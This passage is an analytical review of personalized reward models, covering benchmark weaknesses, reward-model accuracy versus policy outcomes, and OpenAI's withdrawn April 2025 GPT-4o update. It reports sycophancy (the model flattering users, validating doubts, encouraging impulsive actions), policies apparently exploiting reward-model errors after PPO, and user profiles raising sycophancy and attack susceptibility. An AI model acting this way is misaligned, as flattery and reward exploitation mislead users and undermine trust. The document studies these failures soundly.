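The difference in general quality could account for the whole result. Suppose annotators took off at most one point for helpfulness. The averages then imply that 59% of rejected answers and 6% of chosen ones lost a point. If the scores within a pair were independent, a judge who picked the more helpful answer and guessed on ties would be right about 76% of the time, without knowing anything about the user. If every deduction were two points instead, the judge would be right about 63% of the time. Most of the reward models scored between these two values. Small differences in average quality can therefore greatly affect pairwise accuracy.

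This calculation may overstate the problem. The annotators who scored helpfulness also scored coverage of the rubric, so they may have marked down otherwise good answers for missing what the user wanted. A clean test would use annotators who hadn't seen the rubric.

Ma and colleagues checked whether style alone reveals the correct answer. Simple classifiers that saw only function words, such as "the" and "of", or features such as sentence length and punctuation, were 61% to 65% accurate. They consider this low enough to rule out a shortcut, but it is well above 50% and close to the accuracy of several of the reward models. More reassuringly, when a language model paraphrased every answer, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so they probably relied mainly on content. However, the accuracies before paraphrasing differ from those in the main results by up to 6.5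 points, and Ma and colleagues don't explain why.

The high accuracy with the rubric shows that the labels are consistent with the rubrics, but not that the users would have preferred the chosen answers. The chosen answer covers the aspects the rubric lists and the rejected one avoids them, so a model given the rubric only has to check which answer follows it. Salemi and Zamani's human checks do support the rubrics, which scored 4.9 out of 5 for how well they matched what people wanted.

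Researchers can reduce the overlap by choosing different pairs. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) filtered Chatbot Arena and PRISM into the versions later used to test P-GenRM. They kept the real users' pairs on which five language model judges disagreed most. Judges without information about the user were only 52% to 57% accurate on the remaining pairs. The filter removes pairs that general standards settle easily, but it probably also keeps more of the pairs that users labelled carelessly. In *CoPA*, Su, Liu and colleagues looked directly for cases where one person's choice went against a community's consensus, and used them to derive six factors for judging personalized answers. An answer that only satisfies the consensus should do badly in such cases.

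### Earlier posts and predicted rubrics

Accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues tried the obvious way to tell a reward model about a user, which is to put the user's earlier posts in the prompt. Reward models are trained on prompts and answers without user histories, and most of a history is unrelated to the current question. The PhD student had written about ethnomusicology and open-source ethics, among other things. The rejected answer mentions both, so a reward model that gives credit for links to the history could score it higher.

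Ma and colleagues got better results by training a language model, which they call a planner, to predict the rubric from the question and the earlier posts. The reward model then scored the answers with the predicted rubric instead of the posts. This consistently recovered the lost accuracy and often exceeded the accuracy without any history. Instead of working out what the posts implied, the reward model only had to check an answer against a list, which is close to following a stated preference.

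It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from knowing the user. The planner also saw the question, and it had learned what people who ask such questions usually want by training on about 24,000 LaMP-QA questions with rubrics. A planner that saw only the question might have predicted many of the same aspects, but Ma and colleagues don't report that comparison. The earlier posts do contain some useful information, though, since giving language models the personal context improved their answers by up to 39% in Salemi and Zamani's experiments.

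Ma and colleagues also trained five kinds of reward model, including VPL, on Chatbot Arena data, each with and without a summary of the user. The summary raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons for models built on Llama-3.1-8B, but in only 5 of 15 for those built on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. The best average, 70.4%, came from an ordinary Bradley–Terry model built on Llama-3.2-3B without the summary.

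These results are weak evidence about the personalized methods. The benchmark has only one test question per user and none of the past choices that VPL needs, so Ma and colleagues had to use a written description in place of those choices. Their appendix also suggests that the Bradley–Terry model "without profile" received some information about the user, which would make the comparison less clear.

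### Does a higher score lead to a better policy?

Developers use reward models to improve answers, so a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark matters only if it predicts how well the model will improve them. Unlike Zhou and Li, Ma and colleagues tested this, and they claim that accuracy on their benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy.

Personalized RewardBench used six reward models to steer Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. In one test, each reward model chose the best of 16 answers. In the other, each reward model provided the reward for training Qwen2.5-0.5B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A larger language model then scored the answers by how well they covered the users' rubrics. Before any steering, Qwen2.5-0.5B's average score was 0.136.

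| Reward model | Average accuracy (%) | Score with Best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 0.2261 | 0.3332 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5 | 0.1871 | 0.1419 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9 | 0.1904 | 0.1653 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8 | 0.1895 | 0.0933 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 0.1793 | 0.0768 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 0.2193 | 0.3287 |

The most accurate reward model also produced the best policy. But the least accurate one, whose accuracy was close to chance, came second in both tests. After PPO, its policy scored almost as high as the best policy and twice as high as the next-best.

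Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical and averages 0 if they are unrelated. For six models,

ρ = 1 − (sum of d²) / 35,

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 26 for Best-of-16 and 22 for PPO, so the correlations are 0.26 and 0.37. InternLM2-1.8B contributes 16 to each sum, because it is sixth in accuracy and second in use. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. But there is no good reason to leave it out, and a developer choosing by accuracy would have rejected it first.

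With six models, two unrelated rankings would show a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues defend their result by noting that each accuracy is measured on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area. That makes each model's accuracy fairly precise, but the correlation is still computed from six models.

They emphasize another measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives most of its weight to the top of the ranking. Their benchmark scored 0.92 and 0.93 out of 1. With their formula and six models, any ranking that puts the best model first scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order. The high scores therefore mostly reflect putting the best model first, which a random ranking would do one time in six.

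Two features of the experiment make the result harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues turned off the penalty that normally keeps a policy close to its starting point. After PPO, two of the six policies scored lower on average than the untrained one, perhaps because they had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. The result may therefore depend on how well each reward model withstands optimization without that penalty, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure. The policy test also used Personalized RewardBench's own questions and rubrics, which gave that benchmark an advantage over the filtered Chatbot Arena and PRISM data, whose correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

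Some separate evidence suggests that a personalized reward model can improve a policy. Zhang and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter policies with P-GenRM, a reward model they developed. Three language model judges rated how well the answers suited the user on a scale from 1 to 5. The lower bounds of the 95% confidence intervals for the two policies were 3.30 and 3.33, above the upper bounds of 3.17 and 3.23 for the 70-billion-parameter models in the comparison. These results show that P-GenRM's scores were useful for training, but not that a benchmark could have predicted how useful they would be.

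### Following a preference or inferring one

General standards help a great deal on Personalized RewardBench but can't help on RMGAP, where every answer is right once and wrong three times. The higher best accuracy on Personalized RewardBench (75.94%, against 69.97% on RMGAP) therefore doesn't mean that reward models are better at inferring preferences than at following them.

The two benchmarks also test different kinds of preference. Ryan and colleagues distinguish between personalizing an answer's content and personalizing its presentation. RMGAP mainly varies the presentation, while Personalized RewardBench varies the content.

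In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of stating a preference to a language model acting as an assistant by keeping the preference the same and changing only how the user expressed it. They invented 100 users and had each express their preferences in four ways. The user stated the preference directly, mentioned it during a conversation on a related subject, hinted at it through devices such as metaphors and rhetorical questions, or revealed it gradually by describing experiences over several conversations. The assistants' answers fitted the preferences less well as users expressed them less explicitly. The decline was clearest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, because most of the other models made little use of the preferences even when users stated them directly.

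Guo and colleagues also found a weakness in multiple-choice tests. Models did much better at choosing among four options than at judging whether a single option suited the user. Guo and colleagues suspect that the models sometimes picked the option that looked different from the others, without knowing the preference. For example, if a user dislikes something that three of the options contain, the fourth stands out. Pairwise tests don't have an odd one out, but a model can still compare the two answers and spot the one written to avoid the obvious points.

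RMGAP therefore mainly measures whether a reward model can follow a style preference that the prompt states or strongly implies. Personalized RewardBench measures a mixture of general judgment and the ability to guess what a particular person needs on one occasion. It can't show whether a model has learned someone's lasting tastes, because it has only one question per person. Its preferences are unstated only in the sense that the reward model isn't given the descriptions that accompanied the questions, which are the source of the rubrics.

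This difference affects what a developer can do about a low score. Training on more prompts that describe a scenario should help with RMGAP, as it did for Pitis and colleagues. But it won't supply the missing detail of which methodologies the PhD student was comparing. The assistant could get that from the rest of the student's post, or by asking.

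## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: when users' approval conflicts with general standards

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Part of the cause was probably a new reward signal based on users' ratings of answers to their own requests. Although these ratings came from real users, training on them seems to have made the model worse.

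### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) gives the fullest account of the update. OpenAI trained ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, which measured whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published principles for its models' behavior. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

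The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

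An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is

reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × approval score,

where w is the weight on users' approval. A candid answer has a primary score of 1.0 and an approval score of 0.2, while a flattering one has 0.4 and 0.9. At w = 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.84 to 0.50. At w = 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.65 to 0.60. The order changes at a weight of about 0.46, although the scores themselves stay the same. OpenAI's posts don't give the real weights, and its signals may combine in a more complicated way.

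User ratings are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but OpenAI found that they can favor agreeable answers. In its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may like an encouraging answer today and regret following it next month, but the rating records only the first reaction.

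OpenAI changed several things at once and doesn't say how much each contributed, so the effect of user ratings can't be isolated. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI's usual automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Such tests use measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to earn approval should do well on these measures whether or not its answers have improved, so the A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal.

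OpenAI's expert testers provided a more independent check. Some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. Although the Model Spec discourages sycophancy, OpenAI had no specific test for it in its release process. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' doubts and released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behavior was not acceptable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioral problems even when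 A/B test results are good.

### Approval pooled from everyone

OpenAI used the new signal, ratings from ChatGPT's users, to train one model for everyone, and neither post suggests that a person's ratings changed only that person's answers. The incident is therefore an example of a problem with pooled preferences, not customized ones.

A pooled reward model can learn sycophancy from one widely shared preference, the liking for agreement. The user's opinion is often in the prompt, so the reward model can favor whichever answer agrees with it. A language model trained this way may praise a plan to its supporter and criticize the same plan to its opponent, which can look like excessive customization.

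The update shows that two definitions of a general preference can give different results, because what users approve of can differ from what serves them, even when they all approve of the same thing. If a general preference is one that almost everybody would label the same way, a preference for agreeable answers may qualify. Cheng and colleagues' definition also requires the preference to satisfy universal human values, and encouraging someone's rash decision doesn't do that.

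Personalized reward models have the same problem, since they usually learn from a person's choices. If someone consistently chooses flattering answers, a model that predicts those choices will have high pairwise accuracy, whether or not the person would endorse them after thinking about them.

### Customization in ChatGPT

OpenAI's response combined stricter general standards with more customization. It planned to change its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy and to add safeguards for honesty. It also said that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

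At the time, users could adjust ChatGPT by writing custom instructions that described how they wanted it to behave. OpenAI also planned to offer several default personalities and let users influence a conversation through real-time feedback. ChatGPT's memory also allowed customization by retaining details from earlier conversations. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) saw it as a significant departure from giving every user the same defaults in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. By 2026, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini also had memory features.

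Custom instructions are added to the prompt alongside the user's request and don't change the model's parameters. OpenAI's two posts don't mention reward models that differ between users or explain how the planned personalities or real-time feedback would work. A shared reward model could still help by rewarding the policy during training for following each user's instructions. That is the easier task that RMGAP tests, because the preference is in the prompt.

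Some rules stayed outside the user's control. OpenAI started from the principles in the Model Spec and said users should be able to change the default behavior where this was safe and feasible. OpenAI did not say in either post what ChatGPT should do if a user's custom instructions ask it always to agree. The posts describe OpenAI's position in spring 2025, so they are not a guide to today's settings.

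### The case for learning individual preferences

In June 2026, Gârbacea argued that developers should go much further and train language models on individual preferences instead of aggregated ones. One reason is that the "average user" may resemble nobody. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and communication style gets a model that is wrong for them in all three respects. If 60% of people share the majority taste in each respect, and the three tastes are independent, only about 22% share it in all three (0.6³ ≈ 0.22).

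Gârbacea also argues that no way of combining preferences is neutral, citing Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. As she acknowledges, the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, because they learn numerical scores from probabilities of choice. The theorem still supports her view that developers have to make value judgments when they pool preferences, but it doesn't show that they should stop pooling them.

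Her empirical evidence is that personalized models did 15% to 30% better on LaMP, a benchmark that uses people's own reviews, emails and articles. Using someone's writing to produce text for them is a different task from predicting which answers they like. Personalization has brought smaller and less consistent gains in predicting real people's choices between answers.

Gârbacea replies to several objections. The most practical is that separate models for billions of people would cost too much. She answers that developers can store each person's preferences in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. One system, S-LoRA, can serve thousands of adapters on a single graphics processor. This is a good answer on computing costs, but her claim that a few examples per person can be enough is less convincing. In Eldagla and colleagues' test on real annotators, adapting a reward model to 50 choices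 from each new user didn't improve its accuracy.

Another objection is that a model that behaves differently for each user undermines shared standards and makes its developer harder to hold accountable. Gârbacea replies that developers can vary style and emphasis while keeping the same rules for accuracy and safety, and that aggregated models already behave inconsistently. Shared rules are compatible with personalization, but compliance is still difficult to check, because an auditor who tests the default model doesn't learn how it behaves with a particular user's history. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) similarly warns that a system that keeps changing and differs between users is hard to regulate.

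Critics also worry that a model that knows someone's values and emotional weaknesses could manipulate them. Gârbacea replies that giving everyone a model based on majority preferences is also manipulation, because it makes people more alike. She cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. That is a real drawback of a shared default, but it doesn't show the two dangers are equally serious. Outsiders can inspect a shared default much more easily than millions of private conversations, each of which could exploit a different weakness.

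### Does personalization leave nobody worse off?

Gârbacea calls personalization a "genuine Pareto improvement", meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. She argues that people with minority preferences get better answers while the majority keep the answers they already like.

This would be true if the model always identified each person's preferences correctly. But suppose that 60% of users prefer one answer and 40% another, and the model misjudges the preferences of 10% of each group. Compared with giving everyone the majority's answer, the share of users who get the answer they prefer rises from 60% to 90%, but one in ten members of the majority now gets a worse answer. A developer could reduce these losses by keeping the majority's answer as the default unless the model is very confident about a user, though some of the minority would then gain nothing.

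The experimental results are mixed on this point. Zhao and colleagues achieved gains for minority styles with almost no change for majority styles, which supports Gârbacea. But VPL did worse than a pooled model on real people's choices, so many of those people would probably have been worse off with it. Even when average accuracy for the majority stays the same, some of its members may lose while others gain.

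Personalization can also have drawbacks for users who get better answers from it. Kirk and colleagues list the effort of giving feedback, the loss of privacy and the risk of dependency. They point out that people from marginalized groups may have to put in the most effort, because the defaults suit them least. People who can't afford a personalized model may fall further behind those who can.

Gârbacea's own list of risks is also hard to reconcile with her claim that nobody loses. A model could infer a user's health or political views from seemingly harmless preferences. It could also satisfy someone's current values so well that they never reconsider them. Other people may lose too if personalized information leaves citizens with fewer facts in common. She believes developers can manage these risks by limiting what a model personalizes, so her claim depends on those limits working.

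### What personalized reward models can lose

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models lose general abilities when developers adapt them to individuals. They compared eight methods on three datasets. To measure the loss, which they call a "personalization tax", they took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, tuned it separately on individual users' choices, and tested it on RewardBench.

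| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Each user's agreement with the majority | Safety and reasoning after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users | 100% | 51–59% | Much worse |
| PersonalLLM | 8 existing reward models | 87% | 33–93% | Much worse |
| Reddit summaries | 5 human annotators | 49% | 81–87% | Largely unchanged |

The losses on safety and reasoning, which reached 20%, occurred on the two synthetic datasets, where tuning also greatly improved the prediction of users' preferences. On the Reddit summaries, the only dataset with human labels, tuning had little effect on either. The annotators mostly agreed, so there was less to personalize. A pooled model that always predicted the majority choice would match 81% to 87% of each person's labels. Dong and colleagues think people's own consistency probably doesn't exceed 90%, so personalization could add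 at most three to nine percentage points.

These results suggest that the tax is largest when individual preferences differ most from the general ones. The P-SOUPS users differ in the expertise, informativeness and style they want. A reward model that learns to favor informative answers may also favor an informative answer to a dangerous request, as Anthropic's reward models did when trained only on helpfulness. This explanation is an inference, and the synthetic data may have caused some of the loss in other ways. Tuning the same reward model on all users' P-SOUPS pairs would separate the loss due to individual preferences from the loss due to further training on that dataset. Cheng and colleagues' customized models lost no accuracy on harmlessness, so a large safety loss isn't inevitable.

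Dong and colleagues also found a conflict between average accuracy and fairness. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, and the pooled model served this user badly. Training a separate reward model for each user solved the problem. A method that learns shared and individual preferences together was up to 6% more accurate than separate models, but it only partly protected this user. The separate models, which protected the user best, were also the ones that reduced safety and reasoning on the synthetic datasets.

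### Newer tests of personalized assistants

Several studies from 2026 tested assistants that receive information about the user in the prompt or from memory, which is the kind of customization that ChatGPT offers. They don't show what happens to a reward model trained on an individual's preferences.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with a user profile, retrieved memories, both or neither. The profiles covered demographics, health, emotions and preferences. Adding a profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3% on questions whose answers didn't depend on the user, such as mathematics problems.

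Profiles had a larger effect on advice. For each request, Wang and colleagues listed options that would be useful to the person. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of these options when it had no profile and 34.2% when it had one. The omissions varied with attributes such as gender and age, and sometimes followed social stereotypes.

Profiles also increased sycophancy. Wang and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, choosing cases where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with the poster 67.5% of the time without a profile, and adding one raised this rate. In another test, they reversed the preferences in users' profiles, and 94.8% of the responses switched to the opposite view.

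Wang and colleagues' measures may count some welcome adaptation as a problem. One sycophancy score penalizes an answer for being closer to the user's preferences than a general answer is, which is partly what personalization is for. Similarly, someone may prefer three well-chosen suggestions to a nearly complete list. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these changes can be desirable, and their annotators' usefulness ratings didn't fall in proportion to the measured risks. The lower accuracy on mathematics and the support for people who were clearly at fault are stronger evidence of harm.

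They also tried asking each model to consider whether the personal information was necessary before answering. This largely stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from mentioning irrelevant details, but it was less effective against sycophancy. GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting sycophancy rose from 20.3 to 48.0 out of 100, compared with 99.5 when the model had no information about the user. An instruction can apparently remove an unnecessary reference to a user's job more easily than the influence of the user's opinions.

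Evidence on whether personalization makes models safer is mixed. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), assistants with harmless memories were easier to attack in most categories of harm than assistants without memory. The effect was larger when the stored memories were detailed than when they were more abstract. But *CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark of safety for students, reports that giving models a student's profile improved the average safety score of each of the six models compared. The results may differ because the two studies define safety differently. A profile can reveal that an otherwise ordinary answer would be risky for a particular student, while a memory can make a harmful request look more legitimate.

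### Where to set the limits

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues proposed three levels of control over what a personalized model may do. A lower level can't override a higher one.

| Level | Who decides | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed restrictions | The model's developer, following the law | Illegal content, such as threats of violence |
| Optional restrictions and requirements | The developer or the company offering the application | For example, a company's style guide, or a rule to present several views on a contested topic |
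| Personal requirements | The user | Preferences allowed by the other two levels |

For example, a user could ask for a rude or sarcastic assistant, but not for one that gives bomb-making advice if the developer has ruled that out. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that setting these limits gives developers great power, because the limits bind every company and user that relies on the model. In the 2024 version, they add that organizations may reasonably set different limits. One may allow a model to adopt far-left or far-right views, while another permits only views closer to the center.

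Gârbacea divides behavior by subject rather than by who decides. Users can freely choose style, tone, length and technical level. Value-laden topics and emotionally charged situations need safeguards, such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy and safety must stay the same for everyone. The main distinction is whether a behavior mostly affects the user or also affects other people, although she also wants to rule out content that could harm the user.

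Sycophancy is difficult to place in either scheme. The law usually wouldn't exclude it, and the harm often falls on the user who asked for it. In Gârbacea's scheme, it belongs to all three categories, because praise is a matter of tone, encouraging someone's anger happens in an emotionally charged situation, and agreeing with a false claim is a failure of accuracy. A reward model trained on a person's ratings may learn to reward agreement in all three cases, without distinguishing a warm tone from a false statement.

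A developer could deal with this by making the general standard a minimum requirement instead of one part of a weighted total. Gârbacea similarly proposes satisfying users' preferences subject to constraints on safety and on the diversity of information. In the invented example above, the developer could reject any answer with a primary score below 0.7 and let users' approval decide among the rest. The flattering answer scored 0.4, so it would lose no matter how much weight approval received. Users could still choose between a warm answer and a formal one if both met the minimum.

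This works only if the primary score detects sycophancy reliably, and a policy trained on that score could learn to exploit its errors. The developer also has to set the minimum high enough to prevent harmful flattery but low enough to leave room for customized preferences.
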